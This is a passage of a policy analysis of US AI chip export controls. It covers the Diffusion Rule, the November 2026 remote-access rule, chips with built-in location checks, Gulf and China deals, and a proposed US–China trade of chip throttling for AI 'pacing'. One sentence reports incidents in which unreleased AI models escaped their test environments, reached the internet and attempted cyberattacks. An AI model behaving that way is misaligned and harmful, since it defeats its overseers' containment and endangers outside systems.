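A country's allocation could as much as double if its government gave assurances to the US government. The regulations did not specify the assurances, so an administration could have asked for a safety law or simply for help against smuggling. A company's national validated status also depended on an arrangement between its government and the US government, and the company could lose that status if either government withdrew. A condition on chips can therefore give the buyer's government something to negotiate about, even though the company makes most of the promises.

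A company that wanted validated status had to certify that it would follow nineteen guidelines. Many of them dealt with physical and cyber security, in considerable detail:

- The rooms with the servers could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
- Computer systems had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
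- The weights of the most advanced closed models had to sit on dedicated devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, that connection had to be a narrow, reviewed interface.
- Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting, which was meant to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country.
- The company had to track chips in transit, report any theft or loss within 30 days, and send BIS a count of its chips twice a year. An applicant for national status also had to show how it could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

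BIS could inspect records and sites. A company that failed to comply risked losing its status in one country or worldwide, along with its chip allocation.

Other guidelines covered how the company used its computing power. An applicant needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. It also had to ensure that no US-controlled item supported censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection. These conduct conditions show that BIS was prepared to put contested political terms into an export authorisation and leave their interpretation to later decisions.

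The company also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the eighteen partners. It could fine-tune such a model elsewhere, as long as the extra training took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. The definition of "most advanced" changed as open models improved, because BIS excluded any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best openly published one. But this guideline only controlled where a company trained a model. None of the nineteen guidelines required testing for dangerous abilities, so a developer in Japan or Canada could train the same model without such a test.

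Veldara, the imaginary country that ordered 50,000 chips, would have used up its three-year allocation on one data centre if the chips were H100s. With national validated status, the buyer could have imported that many without using any of the allocation. In exchange, it would have had to follow the guidelines and stop relying on advanced Chinese chips throughout its corporate group. The the second requirement goes somewhat beyond the exported goods. A separate Veldaran company with a Chinese-made cluster would have had no obligations to BIS, and its secret training run would not have violated the conditions of the first company's authorisation.

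No buyer had to meet these terms, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with some of the security duties. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule's successor. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The rule is good evidence of what an exporting government can write into a licence, but it is unknown whether foreign data centres would have accepted the duties or whether BIS could have audited them.

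### The rule of November 2026

The measure that rescinded the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule and mainly responds to the renting of chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the new rule aimed to stop such arrangements from circumventing the existing restrictions, and that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

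The official documents refer to "super intelligence" chips and models because, under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The term covers ordinary AI and does not refer to a system that surpasses human beings.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. BIS decides applications case by case. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, including through intermediaries. Commercial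 recommendation systems, like those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster note that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network to operate as one. A customer could apparently stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be of limited use for one very large training run, since connecting the sites would probably make them linked, but they could run many smaller jobs.

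The condition stays with the chips after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian data centre lawfully imports 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The new service exceeds the threshold, so the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must now obtain a licence, even if they had no role in the original sale. BIS has in effect extended an item-specific condition to a service, by treating a change in the chips' use as a new event requiring permission.

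Data centres that were already providing such services before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", so the treatment of existing customers may well lead to a dispute.

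A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore expand more easily than a Singaporean competitor, although both need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

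BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists possible responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- temporary export bans on the foreign companies or people involved, or a place for them on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence.

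The buyer's government does not have to sign anything or regulate AI developers. But it now has a reason to police its own data centres, and the threatened import restrictions resemble the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues want for uncertified states.

All of these conditions are meant to prevent diversion. The rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's human-rights guideline or its detailed security duties for validated data centres. But it shows that a government with little interest in international AI safety rules will still impose conditions on chips, and will extend them beyond the sale when it sees a loophole that helps China.

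The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may yet change the threshold or the treatment of linked sites.

### Building the condition into the chip

Rules about companies depend on paperwork and inspections. An alternative is to build part of the condition into the chip and offer easier access to buyers of a more secure version.

Burga starts from the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. A company in the middle group could import 1,700 H100s, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence, and the rule did not limit how many companies could do so. Someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. A hundred shell companies with concealed owners could have ordered 170,000 chips a year.

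He proposes a limit of 200 chips per company per year in countries that are less trusted or suspected of diversion. His list includes India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. A company in one of these countries could still import 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. The hundred shell companies could then order only 20,000 ordinary chips a year between them. If they ordered certified chips instead, BIS could find out when the chips moved.

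To get the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that its product meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the maker and BIS can regularly verify that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two, which locates the chip to within tens or hundreds of miles. The second is that the chip becomes much less useful for prohibited activities, for example by slowing down when its operating licence expires or by limiting the speed of its connections to other chips. In either case, defeating the feature would have to be costly for every chip, so that a smuggler could not break one and then cheaply unlock ten thousand.

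BIS would certify each chip model once and could withdraw the certificate if the chip's security failed. Burga wants BIS to set the goal and let manufacturers choose the method, partly because nobody can yet write precise specifications for some of the features. Manufacturers would pay for the tests. His precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if it is encrypted strongly enough. The large American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard and advertise that they do.

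The design sensibly allows for the possibility that the security will fail. It adds a restriction on ordinary chips and leaves the limit for certified chips unchanged, so if smugglers defeat the certified chips' security, the exporter is no worse off than under the old exception. Burga would not use the certificate to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined government with physical access to the chips might break any of these features.

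But his draft text is out of date. It amends an exception that BIS created in the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule's provisions. His idea could easily apply to the new licence requirement for the five countries, four of which are on his list. BIS could approve certified chips for Malaysia or Thailand more quickly than ordinary ones. The certificate would then loosen a control, and the exporter would lose that advantage if the security failed.

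Gomes, whose framework also builds the rules into the chips, is more ambitious about where such chips could go. Manufacturers that built in the governance modules would face fewer export restrictions and so could sell in more markets. Because the controls are inside the hardware, he argues, even hostile users would have to work within them. Burga's caution seems better founded. If exporters send a rival more chips because they trust the modules, and the rival then removes the modules, the exporters have supplied computing power they would otherwise have withheld.

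Gomes has a better answer for places with poor internet connections or sensitive government systems, where a chip could check its operating licence offline and receive a renewal at intervals. For old chips outside the scheme, he cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over many years by setting stricter standards for new production. Coverage would improve as new chips replaced old ones, though at first the scheme would do little for a country worried about next year's AI models.

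A government could use the same modules to slow down chips abroad in order to hurt a commercial competitor or suppress research it disliked, and Gomes accepts that even allies may hesitate to buy hardware with a remote off-switch. He would therefore require several parties to sign before any restriction took effect, just as more than one person must agree before certain nuclear weapons can be armed. He also proposes public logs for independent audit, expiry dates for the rules and formal seats for civil society groups. These protections would make the chips more acceptable to buyers, but they would also slow the exporter's response to a breach and require exporters to share a power that the US government now holds alone.

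### Reckless use by a lawful owner

Even a secure chip that stays where it should can be used to train a dangerous model. Suppose a Veldaran company imports certified chips, never moves them and serves no Chinese customers. It trains a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, does no safety tests and publishes the weights. The company would have fully complied with the November 2026 rule. The Diffusion Rule would not have stopped the publication either, because its guidelines exempt anyone who intentionally publishes model weights. Yet the Diffusion Rule's introduction quotes a presidential memorandum's statement that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections.

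Supporters of item-specific conditions can reply that security is a large part of safety. A developer's precautions do little good if a thief can copy the weights and remove the safeguards, so strict rules on storage and staff prevent some of the worst outcomes regardless of the developer's own standards. This is true, but it applies only when someone other than the owner does the damage.

The better reply is that a condition on exported chips can also govern the buyer's conduct. The Diffusion Rule did this for censorship and surveillance. BIS could use the same form of authorisation to require that a large buyer notify it before a major training run, report serious accidents and have outsiders test the model before release. The signed training records in Gomes's framework would help an auditor check the notifications, since the chips themselves would record how much computing a run had used.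 The buyer would accept these duties in return for its allocation and lose the allocation if it ignored them, so its government would not need to pass an AI law.

Adding such duties gives up some of the simplicity that made the narrow approach attractive. A record of computing power cannot show whether a test was any good, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. The exporter can postpone part of that decision by asking for procedures first, since it is easier to agree that an independent evaluator must see a model before release than to agree on which results should block the release. The exporter would still need people who can tell a serious evaluation from a token one, and Burga describes BIS as chronically underfunded and understaffed. The Diffusion Rule dealt with a similar shortage in cybersecurity by relying on outside assessors that the US government had already accredited,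 but the United States has no comparable list of assessors for dangerous AI capabilities.

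## The case for commercial and strategic terms instead of safety terms

An exporter that asks for money or investment does not need AI safety experts. Customs officers can collect a duty, and anyone can check whether a promised data centre exists. In 2025 and 2026 the US government mostly asked for such terms, along with measures to keep chips away from smugglers and the Chinese military. None of its published terms for Gulf deals or sales to China requires buyers to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

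### The argument for selling widely

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, has said, "Winning the AI race = market share." The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made that idea policy. It says American companies should sell the whole "stack" abroad, from chips to models, applications and standards, so that other countries do not build on a rival's. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes Krishnan and several other officials and argues against them.

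The policy relies on early sales tending to bring later ones, because a developer who has written years of software with Nvidia's tools will find it expensive to switch to another maker's chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that the company wanted "to win the support of every developer". She said every licensed sale would benefit the US economy and that American technology could become the world's standard, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*.

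Some officials fear a repeat of 5G. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that countries bought Huawei's network equipment because the United States had no competitive package. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned in 2025 that China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the Global South. Unless American products were just as easy to buy, he wrote, the United States would lose the race in large parts of the world. If he is right, every extra demand on a buyer makes the Chinese offer more attractive, and a country that has switched to Huawei has little reason to listen to American requests about safety.

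Supporters of commercial terms disagree about how to turn sales into influence. The software company Oracle wanted to "flood the zone" by exporting with few restrictions. A government could instead keep its restrictions and lift them only in exchange for concessions. In the Carnegie Endowment's examples, Gulf states could stop investing in China's AI and chip companies, and India could lower its trade barriers and act against smuggling. A government cannot fully pursue both approaches, because once it has lifted its restrictions it has little left to trade.

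The financial argument is weak for China and stronger elsewhere. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed data-centre chips for China brought in $2.4 billion of that, or 2 per cent. Nvidia can evidently pay for its next generation of chips without Chinese customers, but it could hardly do so if strict terms drove away foreign customers in general.

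The comparison with 5G is also flawed because a country that buys Huawei's network equipment has to use Huawei's software, whereas an AI chip will run anybody's model. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they produced in 2024 on American hardware. Many Western companies also run Chinese open models on American chips. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order on exporting the American stack, concedes that the United States could end up subsidising data centres abroad that run Chinese models. He wants American model developers to help build and operate the sites, so that American models come with the chips.

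Huawei made an estimated 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, well short of demand inside China, and was not yet exporting them. Its own plans included no chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Sacks's warning may prove right later, but at the end of 2025 a buyer who disliked American terms had few other suppliers.

### What the Gulf states gave

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and Emirati governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which the Emirati technology company G42 would build. In the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. The governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers,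 and agreed to cooperate on screening customers.

In return, the United Arab Emirates committed to build, finance or invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

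The matching requirement is expensive because the UAE must pay for as much capacity in the United States as each new site adds at home. It still costs less than a tax of the same size, because the investor can expect to earn something from the American site.

Neither announcement specifies the number of chips. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* refers to earlier press reports of a pending deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

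Saudi Arabia reached its agreement in November 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced a memorandum on AI that would give the kingdom access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". It also announced that the kingdom would raise its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The White House listed both among agreements on nuclear energy, minerals and fighter aircraft, and did not describe either as a condition of the other.

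On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then its most advanced product. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* sets out the published conditions in one sentence, which makes the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department added that BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were not yet settled.

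The Diffusion Rule's nineteen guidelines are public, but the public statement on G42 and Humain does not show whether the two companies accepted similar duties, lighter ones, or perhaps some that concern how AI is developed. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent and as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy", but if they are a precedent, the next buyer will have to guess its terms.

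### The draft rule of early 2026

The Commerce Department then considered turning the Gulf approach into a general system. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft rule on chip exports to the whole world. Reuters saw a document describing the plan, and its reporters Alper and Nellis set out the terms on 5 March:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips.** Even these installations could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.
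- **Up to 100,000 chips.** The buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government. According to the document, Saudi Arabia had already had to do this.
- **Up to 200,000 chips.** American export control officials could also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more.** The buyer's country might have to invest in AI data centres in the United States or provide security guarantees.

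Veldara's order for 50,000 chips would have required government assurances but no American investment. The reported terms did not specify what the assurances had to contain, so Washington could have asked for a safety law or for something unrelated to AI. The draft did not cover model weights, which the Diffusion Rule had controlled.

Under the plan, close allies would have lost the easy access that the Diffusion Rule gave them. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, thought the plan could help against smuggling and better secure the largest AI supercomputers. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and said they raised concerns that the administration was more interested in bargaining power over its allies than in security.

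The public record contains much less detail than the Reuters account. The Commerce Department confirmed on X that it was discussing new rules and wanted to formalise the approach of its "historic Middle East agreements", but it did not publish the tiers. A government website listed the draft as under review from 26 February, and the department withdrew it on 13 March. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters, "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft." A former official told her the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.

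Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American AI technology abroad. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai regard the programme as separate from the withdrawn rule. BIS issued a remote-access rule in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes no investment requirement. Some officials were considering the figure of 200,000 chips, but no buyer has ever had to meet it.

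### A share of sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay Washington 15 per cent of their Chinese chip sales in return for licences. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker chip for that market. The agreement reportedly followed a meeting between Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies.

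The payment lacked a legal basis. Kress said later that month that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia told investors that any such request could expose it to lawsuits. As of that August, the company had received licences but shipped no H20s under them, and the widely reported deal had produced no revenue for anyone. Egypt Independent attributed the delay in shipments to the lack of published rules on the payment.

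In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China. In a post quoted in TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025), he wrote that "25% will be paid to the United States of America." He also promised benefits for American workers and taxpayers. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

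This time the government wrote the terms down, in two documents published in January 2026. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposed a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, but exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. It also ruled out "drawback", the refund importers can normally claim on goods they re-export.

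The second document, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), relaxed licensing only for chips exported from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai has to enter the United States first, incur the duty and be re-exported without a refund. Of the two documents, only the proclamation mentions the duty, and it does not mention China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share when the chips are imported.

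The BIS rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Several of its conditions protect American customers. Sales to China must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The total TPP of a product that a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send up to a million to China. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, but only to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated.

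The remaining conditions deal with who uses the chips. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any remote users based in China or seven other countries, or owned by companies there. If the buyer rents out computing power, it and its customers may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

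Read literally, that last condition would stop a customer from openly publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s. This is the closest the rule comes to governing how a buyer develops AI, though the condition's likely purpose is to keep models away from the Chinese military. It would also be hard to enforce. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that American officials can reliably audit any of these promises once the chips are in China, where a buyer can redirect them or hide the real user behind a shell company.

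Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories would make in 2026. Actual sales seem to have been much lower. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

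On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume. If customs valued the chips at their selling price, a 25 per cent duty on the previous quarter's $2.4 billion of sales would have come to about $600 million.

### Whether commercial terms use up leverage

A government that approves a chip sale in return for investment cannot later trade the same delivery for a safety commitment. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that Washington might hand over a strategic technology for minor concessions, such as larger purchases of American soybeans. Carnegie was concerned about the balance of power, but the warning applies equally to safety.

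The usual reply is that buyers would never have agreed to the safety commitment. Governments dislike foreign inspectors, and a buyer that might pay for an American data centre could still refuse to let outsiders examine its models. Tang and Tran make a version of this argument about China, where tighter screening makes the government worry about espionage and gives it another reason to build its own chips. Because the exporter has leverage only while the buyer depends on it, each new condition may shorten the time that leverage lasts.

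The experience with China fits the reply but does not prove it. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis wrote that national security requirements had held up the H200 shipments and might persuade China not to buy at all. But Beijing had its own reasons to limit imports. Tang and Tran mention reports that it approved some foreign chips only for companies that also bought Chinese ones, in a "70:30" ratio. Beijing left 600,000 chips in a warehouse to protect its own industry, and might well have done so under looser terms. Washington probably had little safety leverage to lose by asking for 25 per cent, although chips could still be useful in a broader bargain with China.

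The reply is much weaker in the Gulf. The UAE agreed to let American companies run data centres on its territory, screen customers jointly with a foreign government and adjust its national security rules. These terms intrude on its sovereignty at least as much as a duty to report large training runs would. Its government might have refused a safety term anyway, but there is no public sign that Washington proposed one.

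A commercial deal can also include a safety condition. The cost of an outside evaluation would be small for a buyer that is ready to finance gigawatts of American data centres. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 are 7 per cent of the 500,000 a year that the press reported for the UAE as a whole, so Washington will probably have more licences to grant and could attach new terms to them. Precedent makes this harder, because once G42 and Humain have bought chips on the existing terms, they and their neighbours will expect the same terms next time, and an exporter that adds a safety condition will have to explain why it did not need one before.

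Negotiating country by country also takes up officials' time. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the UAE government. Carnegie doubts that the State and Commerce Departments have the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals at once. A standard safety condition in a published rule would require less bargaining with each buyer, but officials would first have to agree on the condition. In March 2026, they could not even agree on a rule about investment.

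Sacks's warning about Huawei could support asking for safety terms early. If buyers will soon have a Chinese alternative, American leverage is strongest before those chips arrive. Supporters of wide sales would answer that an exporter should use that time first to win customers, who will then find it hard to switch. But a customer's dependence gives Washington influence over safety only if Washington is prepared to threaten to cut off supply later, and a customer who expects that threat has good reason to look for another supplier.

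## The case for using chip supply to bargain with China

China differs from an ordinary buyer because its developers train models close to the frontier, its factories make some AI chips, and the United States already refuses to sell it the best ones. A threat to withhold chips therefore has less force against China than it would against Veldara. China would also want the United States to limit its own AI development, because Beijing is unlikely to slow its developers down while American companies continue at full speed.

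In a bargain, the United States would offer to loosen chip supply, or threaten to tighten it, in exchange for a limit that applied to both countries. Belfield's agreement also lets excluded states regain access to chips, but only on the exporters' terms, whereas a bargain would require the exporter to change its own conduct too.

### Trading throttling for pacing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposed a bargain of this kind in October. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for "pacing", which means slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Their calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

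Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An equal slowdown would do that, because the country that starts behind stays behind. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. In the exchange their subtitle describes, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the United States gives up throttling and both countries keep to an agreed pace.

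Applied to chips, throttling would mean closing the routes by which Chinese developers still get American computing power. Washington could cancel licences for H200-class chips, strictly enforce the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, spend more on catching smugglers, and press allies to stop servicing the chipmaking machines that China already has. It could then offer to reverse some of these steps, or even to sell newer chips. One workable order would be:

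1. Washington prepares the restrictions and tells Beijing when they will take effect.
2. The two governments agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, and on how each will check the other.
3. Inspectors confirm that both countries are within the limit, and the United States releases a first batch of chips.
4. More batches follow as long as the checks succeed. After a breach, deliveries stop and the restrictions take effect.

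Small batches matter because an exporter cannot easily get chips back. Renting is even safer for the exporter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a scenario in which Chinese customers get remote access to American chips through large American cloud companies. Such a company could cut off a customer the same day. Beijing would notice this, and might value rented chips much less than chips in China.

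The size of the offer is harder to settle. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. That could work as ordinary trade policy, but Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a fixed American advantage. A bargain would probably have to let the gap narrow over time.

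### When a deal beats refusal

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The two countries divide 100 points of strategic advantage according to where each expects to end up, and each then loses points for the harm it expects from AI accidents and misuse.

| Outcome | Position (US / China) | Expected harm to each | US total | China total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, supply stays as it is | 60 / 40 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
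| No deal, US throttles supply | 80 / 20 | 25 | 55 | −5 |
| Deal that freezes the US lead | 80 / 20 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Deal with more chips for China | 70 / 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |

If chip supply stays as it is, China expects to narrow the gap, so refusing is worth 15 points to it, while the frozen deal is worth only 10. China therefore refuses the frozen deal, as Goldstein and Salib predict, but it would accept the deal with more chips. The United States gets 60 points from that deal, compared with 55 from throttling supply alone.

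The threat works by making refusal worse for China. If China is sure that refusing will lead to throttling, it faces a payoff of −5 and would accept even the frozen deal. It would still refuse only if it doubted the threat or cared about rank for its own sake.

A country gains from a deal when the deal reduces its expected harm by more than it loses in position. In the table, the deal with more chips reduces harm by 15 points. China gives up 10 points of position compared with present supply, and the United States gives up 10 compared with throttling. Both countries therefore gain, but this result depends on a few assumptions.

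**Both governments must think racing is dangerous.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's interest if losing control of the technology would be harmful enough, and that the perceived harm is rising. Both sides show some evidence of this worry. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named "runaway AI" as one of two risks the leaders should address, and Anthropic reports growing concern among researchers in China's laboratories and policy community. But if Beijing put the harm from racing at only 15 points, it would value present supply at 25 and the deal at only 20, so it would sign only because of the threat.

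**The case for bargaining depends on a deal being much safer than a large American lead.** Suppose throttling gave American developers so much time that expected harm fell from 25 to 15. The United States would then get 65 points by throttling without a deal, so it would have no reason to offer chips.

**Each country must be able to catch the other cheating.** Suppose a country that secretly broke the limit took 25 points of position from the other and raised the harm to each to 20. China's total would rise from 20 to 35 if it cheated, and the American total from 60 to 75 if the United States did. If discovery ended the deal and led to throttling, China would have no incentive to cheat once the chance of detection passed about 38 per cent. For the United States the figure is 75 per cent, because it has less to lose if the deal collapses. On these assumptions, the United States would need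 to be inspected more strictly than China, although American debate is mostly about how to inspect China.

Each country also has to detect violations early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a deal in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Mutual restraint benefits both in this model, but the agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Growth in computing power can change how much time they have, even during a pause. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only one that stops, so a deal that would benefit both may never begin.

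### How much throttling would hurt

Rhodium Group estimates the ratio between the computing power installed in the United States and the computing power available to Chinese firms. The forecasts for 2030 depend on American policy and on how quickly China can expand its own chip production:

| US policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional, with access through US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
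| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement more than triples the gap if Chinese production grows slowly. If production grows quickly, enforcement only raises the ratio from 3 to 5, and China would have much less reason to make concessions. Washington cannot know in advance how fast production will grow, which is a reason to bargain early. The largest effect it can count on comes soon, since Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap in 2027, from 6 to 12.

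For now, chip shortages hurt Chinese developers. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources the company's "most severe problem". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's total chip output will have 4 per cent of the processing power of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027.

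But Washington has to control the chip supply before it can use it to bargain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Rhodium Group considers ending smuggling and unregulated remote access necessary for either American policy. China will not concede much for legal chips if it can get smuggled ones without accepting any limits.

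Throttling also cannot undo training that has finished. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of a future model but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of an existing one. A deal that limited only new training runs would not prevent such a release.

The United States could have used the November 2026 rule as an opening threat. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported the rule on 16 November, days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But BIS presented the rule as closing a loophole, and a restriction pressures Beijing to limit AI development only if Beijing knows that doing so would get the restriction lifted.

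### Whether China would want the chips

A promise of supply may be worth little to a government that expects the supplier to break it. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, China knows the United States could restrict access at any time, so it buys foreign chips while subsidising its own industry. A temporary easing does not change that expectation. Perry World House uses this to argue for keeping the restrictions, but it also weakens the bargain, because if Washington can cut off chips after a breach, it can also cut them off after an election, even if China has complied.

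China has kept the H200 from large-scale import, which suggests that it sees some value in doing without it. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) criticized the United States for offering access for little in return, and said that China did not even want the chips. If so, the United States would have to offer something better, such as newer chips. Chipmaking machines would be more tempting still, but they would help China make its own advanced chips, and once it could make enough of them, the United States could no longer use chip supply to bargain.

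These doubts affect the offer of chips more than the threat to cut off access. Beijing can leave licensed chips unused to help Huawei, but its AI companies still suffer if they lose smuggled chips and the chips they rent abroad. A promise to leave some remote access open might therefore appeal to China more than a large new sale.

### The case for keeping advanced chips from China

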